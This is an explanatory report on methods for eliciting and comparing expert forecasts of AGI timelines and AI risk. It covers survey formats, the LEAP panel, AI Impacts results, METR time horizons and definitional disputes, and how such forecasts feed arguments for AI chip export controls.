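# How expert forecasts of advanced AI and its security risks are elicited, compared and used to argue for chip controls

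## What timeline forecasts and risk estimates are

A timeline forecast is a prediction of when a specified AI capability will exist, given as a date or as probabilities by year. The capability is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at about human level across most or all domains. Some forecasts concern artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI well above human level in all or nearly all domains. A risk estimate is the probability that a specified harm will happen within a specified period, for instance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Researchers can't measure either quantity directly, so they use a planned procedure to get people to state their beliefs as dates or probabilities, which is called elicitation, or they build models that extend past trends.

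The choice of procedure can greatly affect a forecast. In the spring and early summer of 2026, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, asked national security practitioners when AGI would emerge and got a median answer of 2032. In the same months, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked a panel of AI experts about AGI and got 2050. Staff of the institute worked on both projects, so the gap hardly reflects a dispute between rival groups. The two teams surveyed different people, defined the event differently and built their questions differently, and a reader cannot tell from the two years alone how much of the eighteen-year gap comes from each difference.

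### Dates, medians and distributions

Experts who talk about the future often avoid numbers. Philip Tetlock, who has studied forecasting for decades, told a conference session in June 2026 that a phrase such as "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from a 20 to an 80 percent chance (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). He added that prominent experts have little to gain from being more exact, since they can lose status if a number proves wrong.

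A date alone is only somewhat better than a phrase, because someone who answers "2032" might mean the most likely year, the earliest plausible year, or the year by which they are fairly confident the event will have happened. Many surveys therefore ask for the years by which the respondent gives the event a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of having happened. These percentiles are usually written P10, P50 and P90.

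Take one respondent who answers P10 2028, P50 2032 and P90 2050. Write F(t) for the probability that AGI exists by the end of year t. The answers fix three points:

F(2028) = 0.10, F(2032) = 0.50, F(2050) = 0.90

Subtracting each cumulative probability from the next gives the probability the respondent assigns to each period. They see a 10 percent chance that AGI comes by 2028, 40 percent that it comes in the next four years, 40 percent that it comes between 2033 and 2050, and 10 percent that it comes later or never. Their median is 2032, meaning they think AGI is as likely to come after that year as by the end of it. The probability is spread unevenly, at about 10 percentage points a year from 2029 to 2032 and a little over 2 points a year from 2033 to 2050.

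A second respondent might answer 2031, 2032 and 2033. This person has the same median as the first but is far more certain of the date. For an official who wants to know how soon trouble could come, the P10 is more useful than the median, and it differs by three years between the two respondents. For someone deciding how long a law may have to stay in force, the useful figure is the P90, which differs by seventeen years.

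Three answers do not determine a full probability distribution, which gives F(t) for every year, so whoever analyses the survey has to choose a curve that fits them. For example, the first respondent's answers show only that they put the chance of AGI by 2040 between 50 and 90 percent. A straight line between the two known points gives 68 percent, while a curve that climbs fast after 2032 and then flattens gives more.

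The word "median" can also refer to the middle answer in a group, which causes confusion. Suppose five people give P50s of 2029, 2030, 2032, 2040 and 2070. The group's median is 2032, while the average is 2040. If the last person had answered 2300 instead of 2070, the average would rise to 2086 and the median would stay at 2032. If that person had answered "never", there would be no average. Researchers usually report medians because extreme answers affect them less. A headline year is therefore commonly a median of medians, and readers can't tell from it alone how unsure each person was or how widely they disagreed.

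Risk estimates are simpler, giving one probability for one event over one period. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, for example, asked for the probability that AI operates outside human control within ten years. The period matters as much as the percentage, because people who agree completely can give different figures when their surveys cover different periods. Someone who thinks a disaster has a steady 1 percent chance of happening each year should answer about 10 percent for a ten-year question and about 21 percent for a twenty-four-year question.

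### Conditional forecasts

The 2050 figure is a conditional forecast, which means it applies only if a stated condition is met. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked panelists how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The 2050 figure comes from its second question, which asked panelists to assume this would happen and forecast the year.

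Dropping the condition, as in "Experts expect AGI by 2050," overstates the forecast. The median expert gave the condition an 80 percent chance. A panelist who agrees and whose conditional median is 2050 puts the chance of the event by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent, so that panelist's unconditional median is some years later.

Forecasts also need to be updated as time passes without AGI. Suppose the respondent who gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2032 and a 90 percent chance by 2050 reaches the end of 2032 without it. If they have learned nothing else, their chance of AGI by 2050 falls to 80 percent, because 40 of the 50 percentage points they had assigned to later dates or to AGI never arriving fall between 2032 and 2050 (0.4 ÷ 0.5). Their original forecast was not wrong, since it gave even odds that 2032 would end without AGI.

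Risk estimates often have a similar unstated condition. Someone may put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent *if* AGI arrives by 2032, and the chance of that arrival at 50 percent. Early AGI then contributes 5 percentage points to their overall estimate, and any risk from later arrival is added to that. A quoted "10 percent" could be the conditional estimate or the overall one.

For policy, the most useful condition is usually a decision. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that a 20 percent chance of some event tells an official little about whether a given action would shift that chance. They would have forecasters answer questions in pairs or sets: how does the expected date move under one level of investment and under another, or with and without a diplomatic agreement? Few of the well-known AGI figures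 have this form. (Their study, for the policy research organisation RAND, is itself unusual in that language models drafted most of the text, which the human authors then checked and revised.)

### Ways of producing a forecast

A one-off survey gives a questionnaire to a group of people once. It is comparatively quick and can reach a group that nobody has asked before, as the practitioner survey did. But it records opinion at only one point in time, and if a later survey of different people gets different results, it is hard to tell whether opinions changed or the difference comes from who was asked.

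A standing panel surveys the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel sends its members a new set of questions every month or so and sometimes repeats an old one, so the researchers can compare each member's answer with the one they gave nine months earlier. Panels cost more to maintain, and members drop out.

In a forecasting tournament, many people answer the same questions, and the organisers score their answers once the outcomes are known. Tetlock's tournaments identified a small group with a record of exceptional accuracy, whom he calls superforecasters. Many AI studies now compare experts with them. Because scoring depends on known outcomes, a tournament can test skill on questions that close within months or a few years, but not yet on questions about AGI.

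A Delphi study collects answers in repeated anonymous rounds. After each round, the organisers show participants the group's answers, often with the reasons for them, and invite them to revise their own. Anonymity is meant to keep the most senior participant from deciding the outcome. Researchers also use the method for questions other than dates. For example, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite an MIT-led Delphi study in which 272 experts prioritised AI risks.

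Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold let a large crowd forecast the answer to a question and change their forecasts at any time. The platform combines the forecasts and rewards accuracy with points or, in a prediction market, with winnings. Sarma and colleagues note that these platforms react to news faster than annual surveys do. They are weaker on distant questions, partly because a market trader's money stays tied up until the question closes. A platform must also specify in advance exactly what counts as AGI, and the test it chooses tends to be easier to meet than the broad idea of AGI.

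Trend-based models start with measurements instead of opinions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of task that AI agents can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and Sarma and colleagues report signs of a faster recent pace. If the trend continues, going from one-hour tasks to a forty-hour working week would require a little over five doublings, or about three years at seven months per doubling and under two years at four months. Other models project when the computing power available for AI will match an estimate of what the human brain uses. A modest change to one uncertain input can move the results of these models by decades.

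These methods mix in practice. The Forecasting Research Institute includes superforecasters on its panel, and the builder of a trend model still has to judge whether the trend will continue and which point on it counts as AGI. A date from a model therefore also depends on opinion, usually that of far fewer people than a survey date does, though it may look more objective.

### Who asks, and why

Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, argued at the same conference session as Tetlock that researchers tend to start from the academic literature when they should start from questions that policymakers care about. He thinks they do this because they want to know what their field believes and whether those beliefs are any good.

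Governments need time to prepare for advanced AI. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a meeting where two members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, discussed with outside experts which signs might warn of a move towards more general and autonomous AI, and which "no-regrets" steps the United States could take. These steps are worth taking whenever such AI arrives, so they don't require an exact forecast. Other measures, however, depend on timing. Sarma and colleagues cite wargames from 2024 in which the players' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

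AI laboratories both use and make forecasts. OpenAI's Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security leaders about how AI will affect the power of states, and deep technical uncertainty was a central theme. Laboratory leaders also publish their own forecast dates, which are often among the earliest. They know things about unreleased systems that outsiders do not, but they also raise money on the expectation of rapid progress. Sarma and colleagues warn that company forecasts and company spending can each seem to confirm the other.

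The practitioner survey came out of a partnership between the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Campaigners want evidence that a problem is urgent, preferably from people whom officials already trust. When IST (2025) launched the project, it listed timelines, a catastrophic loss of control and policymakers' appetite for risk among the subjects, and noted how little empirical research existed on national security views. A sponsor's interest in the results is a good reason to read the questions and find out who was invited to answer them, but it does not make the results wrong, and IST states that its supporters do not determine its conclusions.

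### Chip controls and the link to a date

An export control is a legal limit on selling or sending specified goods to certain countries or buyers. The United States controls exports of advanced AI chips, the processors companies use to train and run large AI systems, to keep adversaries from developing advanced AI. The Commerce Department can block or allow these exports without asking Congress, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Smuggling undermines these controls. Location verification is a technical check that a chip is still where its export licence or sale allows it to be. In one version, a server at a known place "pings" the chip by sending it a signal and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. In *Tracking AI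 Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Jacob Feldgoise and colleagues judge that such a system is affordable and would give inspectors useful leads, but has significant shortcomings.

People link these measures to a date because controls take time to write, install and enforce, and their value may depend on whether they are working before the capability arrives. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, complains that some of the bill's deadlines are longer than Rehman's own AI timelines. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports, citing unnamed sources, that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package. The bill would require a location or inventory check on advanced chips sent abroad, and the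 committee text that Rehman quotes gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement. For the respondent with P10 2028, a check in force by the end of 2027 would have at least a 90 percent chance of preceding AGI, while one delayed to the end of 2032 would have an even chance.

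## Defining the event and how it will be judged

Before forecasting when AGI will arrive, forecasters need a written definition of what counts as its arrival and a rule for deciding, perhaps decades later, whether it has happened. They call both the rule and the act of applying it "resolution".

Many of the forecast dates circulating in 2026 use one of five definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote one for AGI and one for a benchmark threshold, and used both in the eighth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Two more come from Metaculus's long-running questions on "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system". The AI Futures Project, a group that models AI timelines, forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", which it defines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

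| Event | What must be true | What would still fall short |
|---|---|---|
| AGI (LEAP) | A commercially available system beats the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour | A system that manages this in every occupation but one, costs six times as much as people, or never leaves its maker's premises |
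| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | One system passes a text-only Turing test, scores 90 percent on a test of common-sense reading, reaches the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics after training on fewer than ten SAT exams, and explores all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | A system that proves new theorems but has trained on hundreds of SAT papers |
| First general AI system (Metaculus) | One system passes a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, assembles a model car from instructions, averages 90 percent on a broad set of exam questions with no subject below 75, and solves 90 percent of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt | A system that outperforms every office professional but can't control a robot well enough to build the car |
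| Automated coder (AI Futures Project) | The leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding | A system that writes nearly all the company's code, if the company would still give up the AI before the engineers |
| Eight-hour threshold (LEAP, using METR's measure) | A model succeeds 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more | A model that succeeds 75 percent of the time, or one that excels at everything except software |

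The names are a poor guide to how hard each event is. A system could build the car and pass every other test for the "first general AI system" but still not meet the criteria of the weaker-sounding question because it failed the Atari game test.

Both Metaculus questions require a single system to pass every test. For example, it must be integrated enough to explain its own exam answers, so a bundle of separate programs would not count. In a Turing test, a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. In the harder version, the judges do their best to expose the machine. Specific lists of tests help strangers agree on whether the event has happened. However, the date then depends on whichever test is passed last, and that test may have little to do with general ability. Somebody also has to run the tests. If no laboratory enters its best system for the Atari test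 under the stated rules, the capability could exist for years before the question resolves.

The automated coder is hard to judge for a different reason, which is that no company will ever face the choice in the definition. Observers would have to infer what a company would choose from its hiring, spending and working habits. The project's forecasters used to forecast a different event, the arrival of a "superhuman coder". AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) defined this as a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. A system could be an automated coder but not a superhuman one if it failed at a few hard problems that the best engineer can solve, yet did so much of the remaining work that the company would rather keep it than its staff.

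The eight-hour threshold comes with a method of measurement. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that staff first estimate how long a human expert needs for each task, then fit a logistic curve for each AI agent, which gives its chance of success on tasks of a given length. Write t for the length of a task, h for the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and b for how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. The curve is then:

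P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Setting the probability to 0.8 gives t = h × 0.25^(1/b). If b is 1, a model's 80 percent horizon is a quarter of its 50 percent horizon, so a model that reaches eight hours at 80 percent would reach thirty-two hours at 50 percent. A headline about AI that "can do eight-hour tasks" could therefore describe a model with an eight-hour horizon at 50 percent or a much more capable one with that horizon at 80 percent. METR has also had few tasks longer than eight hours, which makes horizons near that threshold hard to measure.

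Small additions to a question's wording also change the event being forecast. A Metaculus question, *When will an 8 hour, 80% reliability time horizon be achieved*, specifies a model from Anthropic on the scale of its Claude Opus 4, so a rival's model could pass the threshold without resolving it.

The threshold also does not translate into the AI Futures Project's event. The project's original model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) an automated coder would need. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says this approach has huge weaknesses, because nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. The forecasters now also consider coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.

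LEAP shows how much the choice of event matters, because the same panel forecast two events in one survey. The median expert expected a model to reach the eight-hour threshold by 2030, and gave 2050 as the year of AGI if AGI comes this century. The superforecasters gave 2028 and 2047. These gaps of about twenty years are larger than the eighteen years between the AGI dates of LEAP's experts and the national security practitioners, who were given a different definition. Definitions could therefore explain the practitioners' earlier date, though this comparison doesn't prove that they do.

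### How LEAP works

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel built around the people policymakers would be most inclined to consult. Its first three waves included 339 experts: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. The panel also included 60 superforecasters, most of whom had ranked in the top 2 percent of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, and about 1,400 members of the US public. Most of the public group had already put serious effort into earlier studies, so they are probably more practised at forecasting than the general public. The researchers weight the public group's answers to match the US population on traits such as age, education and party.

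A typical monthly survey has five or six forecasting questions. Each question comes with background information, any available past data and the rule for resolving it. Depending on the question, panelists give a probability, a single best estimate, or a set of percentiles (usually the 25th, 50th and 75th). They also explain their answers in writing. In the first three waves, these rationales totaled 1.7 million words, over 600,000 of them from experts and superforecasters. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and the institute adds prizes for accurate forecasts and good rationales.

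Differences between the experts who are invited and those who respond can distort the results. About 28 percent of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI catastrophe is common, compared with 14 percent of those invited. The researchers defined these ties broadly, counting anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. Employees of leading AI laboratories made up 18 percent of invitees but only 8 percent of respondents. Murphy and colleagues gave overrepresented groups less weight and underrepresented groups more, and found that their main conclusions held. But this weighting corrects only for traits the researchers measured, so it wouldn't remove the distortion if the laboratory staff who took part think differently from colleagues who declined.

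The AGI question appeared in the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The experts and superforecasters both gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts gave a 25 percent chance of it by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Someone who held exactly the experts' median views would put the overall chance at 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. A straight line between the last two points reaches 50 percent in about 2057.

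The definition is long and easy to misstate, and the Forecasting Research Institute misstates it in a footnote. The footnote describes the event as a commercial system outperforming top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Top human performance is a higher bar than the 90th percentile, but "the vast majority" of all tasks could be a lower bar than 90 percent of the tasks in every occupation. The footnote also omits the cost limit. A journalist who relied on it would report a different event from the one defined in the main text.

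### Letting the panel decide

Nobody has a test that covers every non-physical occupation, and building one would be a huge project. LEAP avoids the need for one by including the panel's opinion in the definition of the event.

Murphy and colleagues prefer to resolve questions with outside data, such as company reports or published benchmark scores. Where no such data exist, they plan to have panelists "nowcast" the answer, that is, give their best estimate of the true value on the resolution date. They intend to reward these estimates using a scoring method that encourages honesty, since panelists might otherwise choose answers that favour their own past forecasts.

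They may also use intersubjective scoring, which compares a person's answers with those of other participants instead of with an outcome. The blog post *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that asking people to predict other forecasters' answers identifies good forecasters almost as well as scoring them against real results. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) include intersubjective measures among five ways of finding skilled forecasters when questions take many years to resolve. These findings suggest that such scores can help people decide whom to listen to before a question resolves. They are much weaker evidence that a panel will be right when it declares that AGI has arrived, because the scores proved useful on questions that had an independent answer to check against.

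Having a panel decide whether AGI exists makes the question resolvable and spares the institute from being the sole judge, but each forecast then combines a belief about AI with a belief about the panel. A panelist might be almost certain that AGI will exist by 2060 but expect the experts to argue about it until 2070. Anyone forecasting the panel's opinion in the second half of the century is also guessing at the views of people who have not yet joined, since the average respondent in the first wave was 37 and would be 62 in 2050. The panel itself may not exist by then, as the institute has only committed to running LEAP for at least three years.

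### The dispute over "rapid" progress

LEAP's first wave, in the summer of 2025, described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario AI is a capable assistant, in the "moderate" one it is an effective collaborator, and in the "rapid" one it matches or surpasses the best humans in most domains. The researchers asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. On average, the experts answered 23 percent for rapid and 28 percent for slow, leaving 49 percent for moderate.

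Murphy and colleagues first reported these figures as probabilities, writing that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of a world closest to the rapid scenario. Yarrow Bouchard objected in an online forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), that the panel had forecast a vote share rather than a probability. If an election model predicts that a candidate will get 55 percent of the vote, that candidate's chance of winning might be 80 or 90 percent.

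Some algebra shows how far apart the two quantities can be. Let p be a panelist's probability that progress will be rapid. Let r be the share of the panel they expect to choose "rapid" if it is, and s the share they expect to choose it if it isn't. The share they should expect overall is:

expected share = p × r + (1 − p) × s

Suppose someone puts the chance of rapid progress at 23 percent. They expect 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens (r = 0.90) and 20 percent to choose it if it doesn't (s = 0.20). Their answer should be 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20, or about 36 percent. The answer is certain to match their own 23 percent only if they expect the panel to be unanimous and correct, so that r is 1 and s is 0.

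Working backwards is more troubling for a reader of the original report. Someone who answers 23 percent has a probability of rapid progress equal to (0.23 − s) / (r − s), and that depends heavily on what they think of their fellow panelists:

| Expected share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Expected share choosing it if not | Probability of rapid progress implied by an answer of 23 percent |
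|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 0 percent | 23 percent |
| 90 percent | 20 percent | 4 percent |
| 90 percent | 5 percent | 21 percent |
| 60 percent | 5 percent | 33 percent |

Even this assumes that panelists work out an average. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous writer titotal points out that the best answer depends on the scoring rule. LEAP penalises the square of the error, and the average minimises that penalty. If LEAP penalised the absolute error instead, the best answer would be the median outcome. For the person who expects 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20 percent if it is not, the median is 20 percent, because they think rapid progress is less likely.

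titotal also noticed that a footnote in the report described something else again, the probability that panelists would choose each scenario. The researchers had thus asked about a share, described it in the footnote as a probability about the panel's choice, and reported it in the main text as a probability about the world. If they could mix these up, so could the people answering. The question ran to three and a half pages, most of them taken up by the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what panelists were supposed to estimate. At least one superforecaster, David Mathers, has said that he misread it.

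By early December 2025 the researchers had corrected the report and their announcement of it. Both now state that the average expert thinks 23 percent of LEAP panelists will say that the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. This describes the question accurately, but it can't show what people meant by their answers. The 23 percent probably mixes forecasts of how panelists will vote with forecasts of AI itself, in unknown proportions.

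Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, defended the choice to ask about the panel. He argued that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so the institute could never score a direct question, and without scores it can't reward accuracy. He also gave the example of Bob, a stubborn panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Bob's forecast of what his peers will say is still useful, and the researchers can reward him for getting it right. titotal replied that one number cannot separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. Someone might answer 50 percent because they see even odds of rapid progress and trust the panel completely, or because they think the panel will vote at random.

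titotal's remedy is to ask each panelist directly how likely each scenario is, and then to add a question about the panel that can be scored. This seems clearly better. The direct question can use the same long description, so it adds little work, and it supplies the figure most readers were looking for. Karger is on firmer ground when he says that the mistake hardly affects the report's main findings, since other evidence supports them. Still, this was one of 18 questions, and only a handful of those concerned AI progress in general. It was the obvious one to quote against laboratory leaders who expect human-level AI within a few years.

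The 2026 AGI question avoids the confusion between shares and probabilities by asking for the chance that more than half of the panel will agree, which is a yes-or-no event. A panelist's view of the other panelists still affects the answer, though less directly.

### Vague events and narrow ones

Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario is close to AGI, and that calling it "slow" nudges respondents towards expecting more progress. In that scenario, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher, and AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" also covers worlds with less progress than the slow scenario, and that some people think the slow scenario has already happened.

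That exchange shows how vagueness can hide disagreement. If one panelist thinks the slow scenario is nearly AGI and another thinks it describes 2025, they can give the same answer while expecting almost entirely different things. Averaging more answers doesn't fix this. Researchers also can't assume that a change of wording is harmless, because surveys of AI researchers have produced median dates more than sixty years apart depending on whether they asked about all "occupations" or all "tasks".

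Narrow events avoid much of this. In the eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked what 80 percent time horizon METR would record by the end of 2026. The medians for experts, superforecasters and the public were all between 3 and 4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so anyone could check how the forecasts were doing without consulting a panel.

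Narrow questions also need some judgement, though less. For a question about scores on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, Murphy and colleagues had to say in advance how the question would be judged if the problems changed, if nobody published a score, or if a model had seen the problems in training. In some of these cases, at least three outside experts would help settle the answer. Another seemingly simple question asked what share of school lesson time would involve AI tutoring or teaching tools. Panelists read it in opposite ways, and the researchers dropped it from their analysis.

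Benchmarks can also change. Late in 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed, and notes that the benchmark's problem set changes over time. According to a reader's comment on the post, the set had 15 problems, so 33 percent meant solving five. A question like this has a clear answer, but the answer depends on very few problems.

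The larger weakness of narrow events is that they may not be what anyone wants to know about. Eight-hour software tasks matter to an official worried about an adversary's AI only if a system that can do them is also close to designing weapons, attacking networks or speeding up AI research, and a forecast about the tasks contains no information about that link. AGI as LEAP defines it is closer to the official's worry, but a laboratory could use an automated coder internally for years before anything on sale met that definition, and those years might be the ones that matter for security.

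Vague questions are more useful for tracking changes in opinion than for measuring opinion at one time. LEAP has asked twice how AI's impact by 2040 will rank on the Technological Richter Scale, on which Nate Silver places credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Level 8 has no precise upper limit, but a person's idea of a "technology of the century" probably doesn't change much in nine months, so a change in their answer is still informative. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

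One of LEAP's authors, replying to Bouchard, said that no single question can meet every reasonable demand and that the survey should be seen as a portfolio. That is sensible if somebody connects the questions. Murphy and colleagues plan to test whether people who do well on short-term questions hold different views about the long term. Conditional questions would connect the short and long term more directly. A panel could forecast the date of AGI once on the assumption that a model reaches the eight-hour threshold by 2028, and again on the assumption that none does. If the two dates were close together, that would suggest the panelists consider the threshold weak evidence about AGI. If they were ten years apart, an official could learn a good deal about when to expect AGI by watching whether a model reaches the threshold.

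## Asking for dates

Once researchers have defined an event, they must write a question that people can answer in a minute or two, and small differences in how they phrase it can move the answer by decades. The best evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It gives different versions of its questions to randomly chosen groups to see how much the wording matters.

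The survey's main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents should ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being accepted on a jury. They should also "think feasibility, not adoption", so it is enough that someone could build the machines. They must also assume that science continues without major negative disruption, so every HLMI date is a conditional forecast that leaves out the chance of, say, a world war stopping AI research.

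### Who answered in 2023

In October 2023, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published the year before at one of five AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the journal JMLR. It contacted everyone in this group whose details it could find. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports that 2,778 of them, or 15 percent, took part.

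Getting even that many responses took effort. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 reply to critics, Grace describes paying respondents $50 each, announcing the survey in advance and sending many reminders. The reminders seem to matter most. When she tested different invitations in 2022, 8 or 9 percent of people responded, compared with about 17 percent after several reminders. Large surveys often do worse than 15 percent. Grace cites an analysis that would predict about 10 percent for a mailing of this size, and a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues that got 4 percent.

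The 85 percent who didn't answer are a problem only if they would have given different dates. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the topic in the invitation as "the future of AI progress", so that people who worry about AI had no special reason to accept. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 percent reached the end. About 15 percent of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could not have seen past the first three pages.

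The team also looked up details of people who had not responded. Women took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate, though they made up only about a tenth of those invited. People with a first degree from Asia took part at 84 percent of the overall rate, and they expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than everyone else. Full participation would therefore probably have produced a slightly earlier date. If half of the invited researchers had first degrees from Asia, counting them at their full share would make the average date about a year earlier (0.5 × 0.16 × 11).

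These checks make a large distortion unlikely, but they can detect only differences that correlate with traits AI Impacts could look up. For example, researchers who expect HLMI within five years may be too busy to fill in surveys, and comparing degrees and genders would not reveal that. In her most persuasive check, Grace looked only at people who had barely thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, but she applied it to the survey's extinction questions and not to its dates. She also suggests testing more directly by paying some people much more than $50 and seeing whether the extra respondents answer differently.

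### Two formats for the same belief

AI Impacts asks for dates in two formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents say how many years it will take for the event to become 10, 50 and 90 percent likely. In the fixed-years format, they give the chance that the event will happen within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The team randomly assigns each person one format for the whole survey.

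The format shouldn't matter to someone with settled beliefs. Suppose that in 2023 a researcher sees a 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2030, 30 percent by 2033, 50 percent by 2043, 80 percent by 2073 and 90 percent by 2093. Asked in the fixed-probabilities format when the chance will reach 10, 50 and 90 percent, they would answer 7, 20 and 70 years. Asked in the fixed-years format for the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years, they would answer 30, 50 and 80 percent. Both sets of answers lie on the same curve, with a median of 2043.

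Real respondents gave very different answers in the two formats. The group's 50 percent date for HLMI was 17 years away (about 2040) when the survey fixed the probabilities and asked for years, but 34 years away (about 2057) when it fixed the years and asked for probabilities. The survey assigned the formats at random, so the format must have caused nearly all of the difference. The fixed-years format also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

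In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say they don't know which format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight, which produces the published date of 2047. If they had used only one format, the date would have been seven years earlier or ten years later, from the same population in the same month.

It is unclear why the formats produce different answers. People may take hints from the numbers in the question. Respondents asked about 50 years may assume that is a reasonable time to consider and save some probability for it. Someone who starts by naming the year for a 10 percent chance may pick a near date and then not move far enough from it. Many people probably also have only a rough sense of the timescale. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the median answers for when machines could do all jobs were exactly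 50, 100 and 200 years for chances of 10, 50 and 90 percent.

The fixed-years format also gives little direct information about early arrival, because the shortest period it asked about was usually ten years. The combined 2023 forecast gave HLMI a 10 percent chance by 2027, four years after the survey. For the half of respondents who were asked about fixed years, this early part of the forecast comes from the curve that analysts fitted to their answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both fitting such curves and averaging them require judgement.

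### Every task and every occupation

The gap is larger when AI Impacts changes the event's description. Some respondents were asked about the full automation of labour (FAOL) instead of HLMI. An occupation counts as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL arrives when this is true of all occupations. Respondents again had to ignore the advantages of being human and consider feasibility.

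The 2023 respondents gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, by 2047. They gave a 50 percent chance of full automation of labor (FAOL), meaning machines that can do the same for every job, only by 2116. The 10 percent dates were much closer together, at 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL. Jobs consist of tasks, so HLMI should imply FAOL, or at least mean that it is close. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random and received 1,714 answers on HLMI and 774 on FAOL, so differences between the two groups can't plausibly account for the 69 years between the 50 percent dates.

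Grace and colleagues say that they don't know what does. They suggest several possible causes, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue undisrupted. Respondents to the FAOL question may have allowed for wars or other disasters, which would make their dates later. This probably explains some of the gap, but the risk would have to be large to explain most of it. Suppose respondents expected a 1 percent chance each year of a disaster that permanently ended AI research. The chance of such a disaster by 2047 would be about 21 percent, so a 50 percent chance of HLMI by then would fall to 39 percent at the lowest. That would delay the median by some years, but probably not by seven decades.

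The order of the questions also differed. Before the FAOL question, respondents gave dates for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher). They then named a job they thought would be among the last to become automatable, and said when that would happen. Thinking about the hardest job to automate probably leads people to give a later date for all jobs. This isn't obviously a bias, though. FAOL can't arrive before the last job becomes automatable, so the earlier questions may have made people think about the event more carefully than the HLMI respondents did.

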